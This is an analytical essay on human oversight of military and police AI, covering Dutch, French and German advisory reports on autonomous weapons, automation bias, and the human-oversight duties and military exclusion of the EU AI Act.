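The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), an EU watchdog, has since endorsed part of this diagnosis in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The EDPS lists several wrong assumptions, including that a decision is not automated if a human supervises the system, that operators have the authority to decide, and that people and machines work better together. Gaube and colleagues also cite Green in warning that overseers may create an illusion of control.

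The usual reply is that removing the human may be worse. Some overseers do catch serious errors. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) describes call workers who received misleadingly low risk scores from software and used their experience and outside information to take up cases it had recommended ignoring. In-Mind argues that without people, a system can never do better than the machine alone. But Soeffker and Shyshova (2025) ask whether it is right to subordinate a more reliable decision-maker to a less reliable human. In targeting, the answer depends on more than reliability, because a machine, unlike a person, cannot bear legal responsibility.

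The reply is sound, but it does not answer Green's argument, because he did not propose keeping the algorithm and removing the overseer. Suppose that software proposes 1,000 strikes, 5% of them wrong, and that reviewers stop half of the errors. They prevent 25 wrongful attacks, and nobody should want to remove them, but another 25 still go ahead. If the ministry would never have approved the software without the promise of human review, this result should be compared with the campaign it would otherwise have fought. A slower force that made 200 strikes, with the same 5% error rate after its own checks, would have hit ten wrong targets. The promise of review has therefore led to 15 more wrongful attacks, even though the reviewers save lives once the software is in use.

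These numbers are invented, and a more accurate system could reverse the result. A defence ministry can find out which result applies to it only by testing its own reviewers with its own software. The researchers quoted by Ohio State News recommend evaluating people and algorithms together when the technology performs well, moderately and badly. For a targeting system, that would mean running the tests at the pace the ministry expects in war, before the software proposes a real target.

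## Defence advice and its effect in the Netherlands and France

An advisory body can recommend tighter limits on a weapon or better tests of the people who supervise it, but only a government can order them. Four questions help to show whether advice has shaped policy:

- Did the government ask for it?
- Did the government answer it?
- Did the government change a position that it had stated before?
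- Did the government write the change into a rule or a negotiating stance?

A request for advice proves little, because ministers sometimes want support for a decision they have already made. The government's answer is more useful, since it gives members of parliament promises to hold ministers to. A changed position is good evidence if the advice came first and ministers refer to it. A rule or a negotiating stance has the most practical effect, because officials and soldiers have to follow it after the minister has left. Even then, the government may already have been moving in that direction.

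### Two Dutch reports

The Netherlands' Advisory Council on International Affairs (AIV) and Advisory Committee on Public International Law (CAVV) first reported jointly on autonomous weapons in October 2015. They argued that armed forces cannot meet the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution without human control. But they thought people could exercise this control in a "wider loop", which includes choosing the targets, the weapon and the circumstances of the attack. A commander who planned carefully could therefore keep control of a weapon that nobody could stop after launch. Wood later defended much the same view.

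The councils did not call for a ban. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that campaigns for one, criticised the report. Campaigners for a ban generally object that control of this kind may end hours before the weapon picks a target, and by then the people who planned the attack no longer know who is nearby.

On 30 June 2020, the Dutch government asked the councils for an update and sent them nine questions. It wanted to settle its position before a CCW review conference at the end of 2021. The councils finished in December 2021. The English edition, AIV and CAVV's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2022), keeps the premise of the first report but calls for a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

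The councils argue that existing law already prohibits fully autonomous weapons. Such a weapon cannot apply the law's principles on its own, so if people take no part in selecting and attacking the target, nobody applies them. A new protocol to the CCW would therefore only make the prohibition explicit. A weapon with some autonomous functions can be lawful, as long as people keep meaningful control over it.

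They also say that the people who decide to use a weapon need sufficient and effective control, and at least a basic understanding of the information it processes and the context in which they will use it. Control has to begin at the design and procurement stages. When the government buys a weapon, for example, it should assess what the developers have done to reduce automation bias and put this into the contract. The 2015 report had no comparable proposals for each stage.

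The law had changed little since 2015, but the councils thought the danger had grown. They pointed to rising investment by the United States, China, Russia, Israel, Turkey and South Korea, among others. They thought worsening relations between states made international consensus on a treaty less likely, but that the Netherlands should at least say openly what it wanted. They also urged the government to buy weapons with autonomous functions, because people react too slowly to stop threats such as hypersonic missiles.

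The councils were less clear about which weapons the ban should cover. They define a fully autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks specific targets "without human involvement". Elsewhere, they describe the unlawful weapons as ones that learn their own rules and attack without human involvement or without the possibility of human intervention. These descriptions could lead to different results for a munition that searches a road for tanks after losing its radio link. The first would probably permit it, because people chose the road and the type of target. The second might prohibit it because people can no longer intervene, unless a weapon also has to learn its own rules to fall under the ban.

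The Dutch councils call every weapon system they consider permissible "semi-autonomous", including air-defence batteries that fire automatically under supervision. The Pentagon uses the term more narrowly and classes such batteries as autonomous weapon systems. The Dutch government's English texts call the councils' category "partially autonomous".

### The government's reply

The Dutch foreign and defence ministers responded to all ten recommendations in a letter to parliament on 17 June 2022 (Hoekstra and Ollongren, 2022). They took about half a year, although Dutch law allows three months.

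| The councils recommended | The ministers answered |
|---|---|
| 1. Pay more attention to autonomous weapons | Adopted |
| 2. Actively pursue a ban on fully autonomous weapons | Adopted in full, with conditions on how to define them |
| 3. Take a more active part in making international rules for partially autonomous weapons | Adopted, together with recommendation 5 |
| 4. Press states to write weapon reviews into national law | Partly adopted; states may choose another method, and publication in full should not be compulsory |
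| 5. Keep meaningful human control as the basis for rules | Adopted, but without a fixed definition |
| 6. Develop partially autonomous weapons with allies, and control exports and investment | Largely accepted; some of it was already policy |
| 7. Promote common standards in NATO | The Netherlands will argue for them more strongly |
| 8. Make explainable AI the basis of Dutch policy | Accepted |
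| 9. Make agreements with companies and scientific institutions | Accepted |
| 10. Ask for another update | Accepted, but with no date |

The most important change was that the Netherlands came to support a ban on fully autonomous weapons. The ministers sorted the states in the Geneva talks into four groups. The first considered existing law adequate. The second wanted to clarify the law but would not support a ban or new obligations. The third wanted to ban fully autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, and the fourth wanted to ban a large number of autonomous weapons. The ministers admitted that the Netherlands had long belonged to the second group. By accepting the councils' advice, they moved it to the third.

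The Dutch ministers attached three conditions to a ban. It must not cover systems they considered vital to national security, such as Patriot and Goalkeeper, a rapid-firing gun that defends ships against missiles. All states actively developing autonomous weapons should join it. The Dutch armed forces must also be able to study fully autonomous weapons that an enemy might use. The membership condition is the hardest to meet because, as the ministers acknowledged, several major military powers had little interest in such a treaty. This condition gives a future government an easy reason to do nothing, though a ban that bound only its supporters would do little to protect them.

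The exemption for Patriot is reasonable if it applies only to the ban, since a crew supervises the system and may have very little time to stop a missile. But the 2003 shootdowns showed that a government that keeps such a system still needs strict rules for its settings, communications and crew training. The Dutch letter allows such rules but does not set them.

The ministers refused to fix a definition of meaningful human control. They argued that the control a weapon needs depends on its surroundings, since a missile approaching a ship on the open sea calls for different restrictions from a chaotic fight in a crowded city. But they accepted the councils' criteria as "a good basis for regulation". These criteria, which closely resemble the Red Cross limits, are the type of target, how long and over what area the weapon operates, the circumstances, and how people and the machine interact.

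This is a sensible objection to a single number, such as a minimum of 30 seconds for every decision, but it causes a problem for the ban. In the councils' scheme, a weapon is fully autonomous when it lacks meaningful human control. If the government will not say what that control is, nobody can tell which weapons it wants to prohibit. The ministers could have described two or three cases that would lack meaningful human control in any surroundings and still kept their flexibility. A useful case to settle would have been a munition that has no link to an operator and searches a town for vehicles.

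Other answers are weaker than they sound. On explainable AI, the ministers wrote that the mathematical models and the data behind them must be traceable and explainable at all times. Developers would struggle to meet that requirement for large neural networks, and an explanation does not necessarily help an operator notice a mistake. The ministers endorsed agreements with companies but did not repeat the councils' specific request that contracts include efforts against automation bias, so a supplier might not learn from the letter what it had to change.

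The ministers were more specific about weapon reviews. In the Netherlands, a separate committee checks whether new weapons comply with international law, and the defence minister then decides whether the armed forces may use them. The committee publishes its advice online, apart from commercial and operational secrets. The ministers would not make full publication compulsory for all states. They also rejected a proposal that the committee coordinate talks with companies, because this would distract it from legal review. Outsiders can still examine more in the Netherlands than in Germany, which does not publish its findings.

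The councils had also suggested considering strict state responsibility, which would make a state responsible for damage from an autonomous weapon even if it had taken every reasonable care. This would matter most after a technical failure. The ministers replied that international law does not currently contain this rule, but promised to explore it. It may have been the councils' most valuable idea for victims, because an injured civilian can rarely prove what went wrong inside a weapon's software, though it could also have been the most expensive for the government.

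### SALA and SALIA in France

Hoekstra and Ollongren warned that too narrow a definition could make a ban meaningless in practice. France's definition runs that risk.

Florence Parly, then the armed forces minister, announced in a speech in April 2019 that France would not use lethal autonomous weapons. On 10 January 2020, the day she inaugurated the Defence Ethics Committee (Comité d'éthique de la défense), she asked it for an opinion on them. The committee's opinion, *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie dans les systèmes d'armes létaux*, dated 29 April 2021, distinguishes two kinds of weapon.

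| | SALA (lethal autonomous weapon system) | SALIA (lethal weapon system with autonomous functions) |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of operation | Its programming lets it change its own rules, including those for attacking targets, beyond the limits that people set | It stays within limits on its task, area and time |
| Commander's part | It can act without a commander's assessment of the situation | A commander assesses the situation, assigns the task and remains responsible |
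| Safeguards | None that keep it within its limits | Technical guarantees or built-in features against failure, misuse and loss of command |
| Committee's advice | France should not use, make or export it | France may use it under conditions |

The committee objected to SALA mainly because a weapon that rewrites its own mission would break the chain of command from the political authorities to the soldier, and would violate the French constitutional principle that the state must be able to dispose freely of its armed forces. The committee added that nobody could be sure such a weapon would respect the law of armed conflict, and that using it would offend soldiers' honour and dignity. It gave the example of a soldier threatened by an armed person with an adult's build and a child's face. Even trained soldiers do not always resolve that dilemma the same way, so programmers would struggle to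 write a rule for it.

Because the committee emphasises command, it allows a SALIA to identify, classify, intercept and engage targets without a person approving each attack. The munition that searches a road for tanks would probably qualify as a SALIA if its software kept to fixed rules, a commander set where and when it could operate, and it had adequate safeguards.

In July 2020, two members of parliament, Claude de Ganay and Fabien Gouttefarde, had defined a SALA differently, as a weapon that can choose and attack a target in a changing environment without human intervention. The same munition would fit their definition. They also observed that France and other major military powers preferred narrower definitions than campaign groups did.

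The committee noted that the official French definitions describe weapons that do not currently exist. It reported that some experts consider a weapon that modifies its own programming a contradiction in terms, because people would have had to program that ability. France therefore gives up little today by renouncing SALA. The renunciation could matter later, since the committee thought these weapons conceivable in the medium term and expected that some states or terrorist groups might want them. For this reason, it recommended continuing research, including into defences against them.

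The conditions for SALIA are more useful than the main distinction. Commanders must set an objective, geographical and time limits, constraints and rules of engagement for every mission. Only the chain of command may change the objective or cancel the mission, and it must explicitly approve any new limits, however urgent the situation. One SALIA must not give another a task beyond the original limits. These rules would be well suited to preventing a group of drones from gradually moving into the next village as they passed targets to one another.

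The French committee's 2021 recommendations are weaker on intervention after launch. The committee asked for emergency shutdown mechanisms only where appropriate, while the Bundestag's researchers concluded that in most places where civilians may appear, someone must be able to intervene. A French commander could satisfy much of the 2021 opinion with good planning and technical safeguards and still be unable to stop an attack if a repair crew arrived unexpectedly.

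The committee also left room for two practices close to the limit it had set. It did not rule out learning during a mission, but asked the ministry to define the conditions for it. It also acknowledged that a commander might, in exceptional cases, see a military advantage in letting a weapon go beyond its specification. It concluded that good intentions were not enough to separate SALIA from SALA, and that technical or organisational guarantees were required. This convincingly answers commanders who believe they can be trusted not to cross the limit, but the ministry would have to turn the requirement into tests that a weapon could fail.

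### The later opinions

The committee published its first opinion, on the "augmented soldier", on 4 December 2020. IRSEM (2021), the armed forces ministry's strategic research institute, called it a fundamental step in understanding how armed forces enhance soldiers' abilities. After its opinion on lethal weapons, the committee published three more in 2022, on soldiers' digital environment, ethics in military training and the defence of space, and one in 2024 on civilians' role in national defence. Its seventh opinion was on AI.

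The Comité d'éthique de la défense took up decision-support systems gradually. In 2021 it excluded them from its work on weapons because they are not lethal in themselves, and said it would gain nothing by mixing the two subjects. Its conditions would therefore not have covered software that put a bakery on a target list. In January 2021 Parly requested a separate opinion on digital tools, which the committee described as a continuation of its work on weapons. The committee recommended particular attention to human factors, and repeated this advice in its opinion on AI.

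The committee wrote its AI opinion, the *Avis sur l'usage des technologies d'intelligence artificielle par les forces armées* (2025), at the minister's request. An amendment from the left-wing party La France insoumise in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, dates the opinion's recommendations to 12 February 2025, just after an international AI summit in Paris. The opinion's contents are consistent with this date, since it refers to the European Union's AI Act of June 2024 and to systems that the ministry's AI agency showed at a trade fair that year.

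The committee's advice sets out nine principles and twelve recommendations, and covers uses from translation and pilot training to targeting. The third and longest part explains how the armed forces can keep control of a system, from legal review through design and use to the lessons units report afterwards. The committee argues that AI is not itself a weapon, so no treaty could prohibit it as one, but that some uses may be unlawful because nobody can limit their effects. It wants developers to test each system for defined uses and to repeat the checks as the system or its use changes. It also wants ergonomic studies under real operating conditions, including when equipment works badly.

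On decision support, the committee says that people must evaluate the risk and decide whether to accept it. Operators and commanders may reject the software's recommendation, and their superiors should treat doubt as legitimate. Commanders who are unsure should make the checks they need "when possible". Treating doubt as legitimate would help the officer who has to file a report only when she aborts an attack, because rejecting the recommendation would no longer look like disobedience. But she would still have a problem if the operation left no time to check.

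### Adjustable automation

The sixth recommendation is the most contentious. The committee wants systems that let commanders and their delegates raise or lower the level of automation, because the acceptable level varies with circumstances. A battery might require approval for every shot on a quiet day but fire automatically when dozens of drones approach at once. If the level were fixed, either the battery would always fire automatically or a large attack could overwhelm it.

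La France insoumise called the wording ambiguous, and the criticism is partly justified. The committee says that software should be able to offer reliable "reflex solutions" when a decision-maker is mentally overloaded. But overloaded people are also the least able to notice when the software is wrong. The committee also warns against people who let themselves be carried along by a system's results, and a commander who accepts a reflex solution in an emergency may be doing that.

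The danger also depends on how long the higher setting lasts. Suppose a friendly aircraft crosses a battery's area every half hour. A crew that used automatic fire for a 20-minute attack would expose fewer than one friendly aircraft on average, but if it forgot to switch back for a day, it would expose 48. An armed force could reduce this risk by deciding in peacetime which functions may become automatic and by making the setting expire unless a commander renews it. The committee requires commanders to report their decisions to a higher authority, which is a start, but it does not propose an expiry.

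At a hearing in December 2025, José Gonzalez, a member of parliament for the far-right National Rally, asked the committee's president, Bernard Pêcheur, how soldiers can remain responsible if they have no time to doubt or check AI output. He also asked whether the committee had identified "cognitive red lines" beyond which a person no longer controls the decision (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 27*, 2025). The AI opinion sets no such threshold, but it lists factors that affect control, including fatigue, stress and competence, and calls for experiments to determine how much control is enough.

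### Noticing failures and fighting without AI

The committee wants soldiers trained to recognise when an AI function has become degraded, contaminated or inadequate, and to take over. One of its examples is DeMAIA, which monitors the images from six cameras on a Griffon armoured vehicle and draws a red rectangle around people and equipment up to three kilometres away. The crew would need such training because they would find it hard to follow all six images themselves.

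A cracked or muddy lens could make the software miss people without triggering an alarm. Suppose it normally marks nine people out of ten but now marks only three. A crew that looks only at the rectangles would miss the other seven, and an empty screen would seem reassuring. If the crew could find six out of ten by scanning the images themselves, they would now do better without the software, but only if they knew something was wrong.

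General warnings about AI would not teach crews this. During an exercise, instructors could secretly cover a lens or corrupt an image and time how long the crew took to notice. In the field, a crew could check whether the system marked a colleague standing at a known distance. These checks resemble the planted errors that would test analysts, and would give a ministry a detection rate to track from year to year. The committee recommends the training but not a standard that crews must reach.

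It also recommends that soldiers keep learning the basic skills of their trade, so that they can fight when AI works badly or not at all. This is an ordinary military precaution, since an enemy may jam communications. It also helps oversight, because an analyst who has never searched drone footage unaided has little basis for rejecting the software's label. But practising without AI takes training time, which an army that bought AI to save staff may be reluctant to give, and a broad recommendation will not protect that time when a unit is busy.

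The committee also wants the forces to define the responsibilities of manufacturers, data annotators, programmers, users, supervisors and decision-makers. This could satisfy the tracing condition if at least one of them both knew the system's limits and accepted responsibility for its effects. Naming many responsible people does not guarantee this, and the forces would still have to make sure that a commander about to rely on the system learned of any weakness its programmers knew about.

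### What changed in each country

The four questions give different results for the two reports on autonomous weapons.

| Question | Netherlands, report of 2021 | France, opinion of 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the government ask? | Yes, in June 2020 | Yes, in January 2020 |
| Did it answer? | Yes, point by point, in a letter to parliament | Briefly at first; the ministry promised to study the opinion and comment later |
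| Did it change its position? | Yes, it accepted the call for a ban | Not on the main point; it had renounced SALA in April 2019 |
| Did it write the change into a rule or a negotiating stance? | Yes, the reply became the basis of policy and of its work in Geneva | Its stance in Geneva fits the opinion, but most of it is older |

The Dutch case is strong but not conclusive evidence that advice changed policy. The ministers described their old position, accepted advice that contradicted it and called their reply the new basis for policy. But Parliament had been debating the subject and other states had already begun to support a ban, so the councils may have given the ministers a respectable reason for a change they were ready to make. Even so, the councils supplied much of the new policy's content, including the criteria for control.

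The French committee, by contrast, called the government's existing decision indisputable. ActuIA, a French AI news site, reported that the committee's conclusions confirmed positions France had held for several years. The ministry responded by condemning any wish to develop, use or export fully autonomous weapons. The committee's main contribution was the new category of SALIA, which identified the systems the ministry could keep and gave it a way to describe them in public.

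In Geneva in July 2022, the Netherlands and France joined five other European states in proposing to outlaw weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and to regulate other lethal weapons with autonomous features. The proposal fits the Dutch reply, written a month earlier, and resembles the French distinction between SALA and SALIA. In 2019, France had already defined fully autonomous weapons by the absence of human control, so its committee deserves only part of the credit.

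Neither country had obtained the treaty ban it favoured by November 2026, when the Geneva conference ended without a mandate to negotiate one. The Dutch position of 2022 therefore remained a promise to seek international rules. The Dutch government held the international conference on military AI that it had announced in the same letter, in The Hague in February 2023, but the conference could not bind armed forces.

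A major war may put pressure on France's refusal of SALA. Theatrum Belli's *Le chef militaire et l'automatisation du combat*, a French military commentary, recalls that France first accepted drones on condition that they were unarmed, then armed them as wars changed, and it questions how long the principle of human control can withstand advances in AI. At the December 2025 hearing, Pêcheur said that respecting the law of armed conflict would be a major challenge against enemies who recognise no restraint, and he called for a "realistic" approach to that law. He announced that the committee's next opinion would deal with high-intensity war. That opinion could strengthen or loosen the conditions for adjustable automation.

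The effect of the AI opinion is harder to trace. The ministry had already issued its AI strategy in January 2024, so the committee did not set the overall direction. Most of the committee's recommendations concern training, testing and lines of responsibility. If the forces had adopted them, the evidence would appear more in exercise schedules, weapon specifications and error reports than in ministers' speeches.

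### Can a minister's committee be independent?

The French minister appoints all 18 members of the committee for three-year terms and can renew each member once. The minister also requested the opinions on autonomous weapons, digital tools and AI. In the membership that began in March 2023, seven people held or had held military rank, and an eighth advised the ministry's procurement directorate. One of the generals, Hervé de Courrèges, had worked in the defence minister's private office, according to biographies published by the Ministère des Armées. The list also includes academics, a neurologist and a former finance inspector, but nobody from a disarmament group or the Red Cross.

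Such a committee can still give honest advice. Its members understand weapons and can visit units that would not admit campaigners. Soldiers may take a warning about degraded software more seriously from a former army chief than from a philosopher. The committee has published all seven of its opinions, so readers can check its reasoning. Pêcheur had spent much of his career at the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, so his reputation did not depend on the ministry.

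The committee's purpose limits it more than its members do. Pêcheur told parliament that the minister had created it to explain ethical challenges, propose options, inform citizens and ultimately help the armed forces remain superior while preserving their values, not to punish misconduct or fill gaps in the law. A committee with this purpose will tend to ask how France can use a technology acceptably, and is less likely to ask whether France should give up something its generals want. The narrow definition of SALA is what one would expect from such a committee.

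The Dutch example suggests that advisers do not agree with a government just because it asked for their advice. The government appointed those councils too, and a retired lieutenant general, Jan Broeks, chaired the group that drafted the 2021 report. Yet his group told the government to support a ban it had long declined to back. The group worked with specialists in international law, and everyone involved knew that ministers would have to respond publicly.

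France could adopt that last feature without replacing any committee members. If the minister had to answer each recommendation within a fixed period, parliament could ask why crews had no test for degraded software or why a weapon lacked an emergency shutdown. Parliament could also gain the right to send the committee questions, as the Dutch parliament can. The minister would then have less control over which subjects the committee examined, and committee members would keep their access to the forces.

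## The German Ethics Council and European law on security AI

The German Ethics Council studied civilian uses of AI, whereas the Dutch and French advisers wrote about weapons for the ministers who buy them. In October 2020 the president of the Bundestag asked the Council to examine the ethics of relations between people and machines. Its report, *Humans and Machines* (2023), appeared on 20 March 2023 and covers medicine, school education, public communication and public administration. Its discussion of the police is the closest it comes to armed force.

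The European Union's AI Act makes a similar distinction. It requires that people be able to oversee riskier police AI systems in specified ways, but it does not cover military uses. Both texts still matter for military AI, because questions of responsibility arise in both police and military work, and because one company may sell the same model to farmers, police forces and armies.

### Why the Council denies that machines act

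The German Ethics Council begins its argument with reason, then moves to action and responsibility. It considers intelligence necessary for reason but not sufficient. It distinguishes theoretical reason, which seeks knowledge, from practical reason, which seeks a responsible course of action over the long term. Practical reason, it says, needs eight abilities: understanding moral terms, telling situations apart with empathy, weighing conflicting values, applying rules reflectively, grasping complex circumstances intuitively, discernment, justifying one's judgments, and controlling one's impulses well enough to act on those judgments. Software may imitate some of these abilities. The Council argues that in people they depend on one another, on having a body and on growing up in a society, so a program that matched two or three of them would still lack reason.

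On this account, an activity counts as an action only if it is purposive, intentional and controlled. A drone that dives on a tractor has an effect on the world, but it has no purpose of its own, so it does not act. It cannot be morally responsible either, because only those who can act can bear responsibility. Responsibility can therefore lie only with the people who designed, bought and used the drone, and with the institutions they work for.

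The Council describes responsibility as a relation with five parts: who is responsible, for what, to whom, before which authority and under which norm. After a mistaken strike on a bakery, for example, the commander might be responsible to the families for the deaths, before a military court and under the law of armed conflict. A defence policy that provides only for a "responsible commander" specifies who is responsible but leaves open whether the families can take their complaint anywhere.

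This reasoning assumes that machines have no intentions, which some philosophers reject. Functionalists define mental states by what they do, so they think a machine with the right organisation could have intentions. The Council replies that experience also has a felt quality, which outward behaviour does not reveal. It cites John Searle's thought experiment about a person who answers questions in Chinese by following instructions, without knowing the language. The dispute remains open, but the practical conclusion can hold even if machines have intentions. Such a machine would still have no money to pay compensation and nothing to lose in prison, so victims would need a person to answer to them.

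People who agree that machines do not act can still disagree about when humans must exercise control. Wood starts from nearly the same premise as the Council and concludes that people can exercise all the necessary control before launch. The Council wants a person with the power to decide at the end of any technical process, someone who is both able and obliged to take responsibility. It was not writing about weapons, but when a munition picks its own target after losing its radio link, no person is there to decide at the end of the process.

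### Expanding or diminishing authorship

The Council judges any use of AI by whether it expands or diminishes human authorship, meaning people's capacity to originate events and to guide their actions by rules they have set themselves. It sorts the effects into expansion, diminishment and replacement. Software that finds tumours earlier expands what doctors can do for patients, but it diminishes their authorship if they then forget how to read a scan. The Council considers outright replacement unacceptable wherever an activity's purpose depends on people meeting each other, as it often does in teaching and care.

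People's role in decisions can be diminished without anyone intending it. The German Ethics Council warns that, through automation bias, software that formally only supports decisions can come to make them in effect. This warning applies at least as well to the analyst who approves a name in 20 seconds as to a welfare official.

The test has no threshold, however, and it can give opposite answers about the same system for different people. Target-ranking software expands a commander's options, may reduce an analyst's role to clicking a button, and can take every option away from the people being bombed. In a German Ethics Council press release (2023), Judith Simon, who chaired the working group, asked people to identify whose room for action grows and whose shrinks. This is the most useful part of the test for military purposes, because armed forces tend to assess an AI system by what it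 does for its users, who are not the people it affects most.

### Policing and probation

The Council treats the police and the probation service as branches of public administration, where citizens are subject to state power and often cannot refuse it. It starts from the principle in German law that weighing consequences is never enough to settle what is lawful, because some rights hold unconditionally. Officials therefore cannot leave every decision to software that calculates the best overall result.

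In probation, algorithms estimate the risk that an offender poses. The Council sees a benefit in this because professionals often judge such risks by intuition, and data can give their assessments a better basis or correct them. But an officer may adopt the score without checking it, and a biased score can unjustly deny someone opportunities. The same software can also help expose old prejudices in an agency's decisions.

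Predictive policing uses software to forecast where crimes will happen or who will commit them. The German Ethics Council calls forecasts about individuals especially controversial. Better forecasts might protect victims, but a mistake seriously harms the person wrongly classified, and because the error is in the software, it recurs wherever the police use it. The Council also fears that police who work from such classifications will come to see people as bundles of data and pay little attention to the social causes of crime.

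A calculation with invented numbers shows how large the first problem can be. Suppose a tool scores 100,000 adults, of whom 100 will commit a serious violent crime within a year. It flags 80 of those 100 and 1% of everyone else, which is 999 people. Of the 1,079 people flagged to the police, about 93% would not commit such a crime. An officer who treats a flag as a finding will usually be wrong, even though the tool looks accurate.

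The Council recommends that officials examine individual cases more closely the more a decision affects someone's legal position. It also recommends that agencies set binding quality standards for software and look critically at how they buy it. In its view, users need to know the software's limits and likely biases, and the people affected need effective rights to inspect and challenge decisions.

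Officials usually have to explain themselves when they depart from a recommendation, which gives them a reason to follow it. In its most original proposal, the Council suggests examining whether to reverse this duty, so that officials would have to justify following the software. This would remove the incentive to proceed for the drone officer who files a report only when she aborts an attack. But if she receives 60 recommendations a day and needs five minutes to justify each one she accepts, accepting them all takes five hours. She might paste in the same sentence every time, or reject sound recommendations to save work. An incentive to reject when in doubt is easier to defend in target selection than in a welfare office, where people could lose help they need.

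The Council neither endorses nor rejects predictive policing as such. It asks for a careful balance between intrusions into privacy and the chance of much better protection, and for a broad public debate about freedom and security. It adds that a state bound by the rule of law cannot prevent every crime. The AI Act is firmer on one point, as Article 5 prohibits systems that predict, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether a person will offend. Police may still use software to support a human assessment based on verifiable facts linked to a crime.

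### From European advice to Article 14

Two groups that advised the European Commission worked on human oversight before the Council did. One of them, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, published its *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and 'Autonomous' Systems* in March 2018. The group held that only human beings can be autonomous in the moral sense and that nobody can shift moral responsibility onto a machine. It noted that the phrase "meaningful human control" came from the debate about weapons, and it treated such control as a condition of moral responsibility for AI and robotics in general.

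The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which the Commission appointed in 2018, issued its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. The first of the guidelines' seven requirements is human agency and oversight. The group thought that keeping a human in the loop for every decision was often neither possible nor desirable. Besides a human in or on the loop, it described a human in command, who oversees the system's wider effects and decides whether and when to use it. The group's checklist for developers included questions about a stop button and safeguards against relying too much on the system. The group also named lethal autonomous weapons as a critical concern and supported the European Parliament's call for a ban.

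The guidelines were not binding, but legislators cited them and their seven principles in Recital 27 of the AI Act. Article 14 turns the first principle into legal duties for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many uses in policing, border control, hiring and welfare. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Oversight must match the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. The provider can build safeguards into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to take.

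Suppose a police force buys software that compares faces in video from public places with photographs of wanted people. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable the officers who oversee it to do five things:

- understand its capacities and limits and watch for faults, for example a rise in false matches after dark;
- remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system makes recommendations;
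- interpret its output correctly, since a similarity score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that the match is right;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state.

These duties mainly cover two of Sterz and colleagues' conditions, knowledge and the power to act. Another article obliges deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Article 14 does not ensure that overseers want to prevent harm, and a product rule that did would be hard to write.

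The duty on automation bias is the weakest of the five because it requires only awareness. In the cockpit experiments described earlier, teaching people about the bias reduced only one kind of error. A provider could meet the duty with an on-screen warning. Measuring how many planted errors overseers catch would reveal much more, but Article 14 does not require it.

The power to stop an AI system depends on what counts as a safe state for that system. Stopping face-matching software only leaves officers without matches. A drone has to land or fly home, and stopping it may be dangerous if it carries the only camera watching a child in a river.

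### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, typically by their faces and without their active involvement. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. According to the Act's recitals, the person operating the system may be one of them.

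The rule is useful mostly because it requires officers to check matches "separately". Suppose each officer wrongly confirms 10% of false matches. If two officers judge independently, both will confirm only 1% of the false matches. If the second looks at the same blurred picture and repeats half of the first officer's mistakes, the figure rises to 5%. The second check also rejects some correct matches. If each officer recognises 90% of them, two independent officers will both confirm 81%.

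The Act makes an exception to the two-person requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where European or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. Authorities in these areas are the most likely to use such systems, and they can detain or deport someone after a false match. Urgency explains part of the exception, since a lone officer may have a minute to find a man with a knife in a station. But it is a poor reason to drop the second check when officers search recorded footage a week later, and the Act leaves it to legislators to distinguish the two cases.

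None of these duties applied by the start of December 2026. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. Most high-risk duties were due on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, on 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus. The package entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties for uses such as policing now begin on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and until then police forces may buy face-matching software that does not meet Article 14. The duties for AI in regulated products now begin on 2 August 2028.

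### One vision model and three customers

Under Article 2(3), the Act does not apply to AI systems "where and in so far as" people supply or use them exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whatever type of organisation they work for. The exclusion therefore covers a private contractor that uses AI only to analyse drone footage for an intelligence service. The Act may still apply when a soldier uses an AI system for other purposes.

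Recital 24 explains how this works for dual-use systems. For example, a company could sell a farm, a police force and an army the same model for finding people, animals and vehicles in drone pictures.

| User | Purpose | Does the AI Act apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Farm | Counting cattle | Yes, but probably without high-risk duties |
| Police | Looking for a lost hiker | Yes, but probably without high-risk duties |
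| Police | Identifying people by face, with an added function | Yes, as a high-risk use; live use in public places is already prohibited with exceptions |
| Army | Finding tanks | No |
| Army | Finding people after a flood | Yes, for that use |
| Police | Tracking suspects with the army's version | Yes; the police must make sure that it complies |

The company has to comply with the Act when it sells the model for civilian purposes, but its sale to the farm does not bring the army's search for tanks under the Act. That search also stays outside the Act if the army takes the existing civilian model and retrains it on pictures of tanks.

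The flood case comes from a legal opinion of January 2025, in which the German defence ministry (BMVg) examined the exclusion. The ministry reprints the opinion as an annex to its AI policy, *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). Its lawyers warned colleagues that the ministry's use of a system does not by itself exempt that system from the Act. The military purpose has to be definite and objectively verifiable, and a claim of possible military use is not enough. Exercises and preparations for operations count as military, but disaster relief does not, even when soldiers provide it. Applying the Act to a model that spots people on roofs may place little burden on the army, but software that set priorities for dispatching emergency services would be a high-risk system.

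The BMVg lawyers cite the European Court of Justice, which limits national security to serious threats to the basic structures of the state or society, such as terrorism. The term does not cover migration, border control or ordinary law enforcement, even against serious crime. For example, a police unit's use of the vision model to find burglars would not count as national security.

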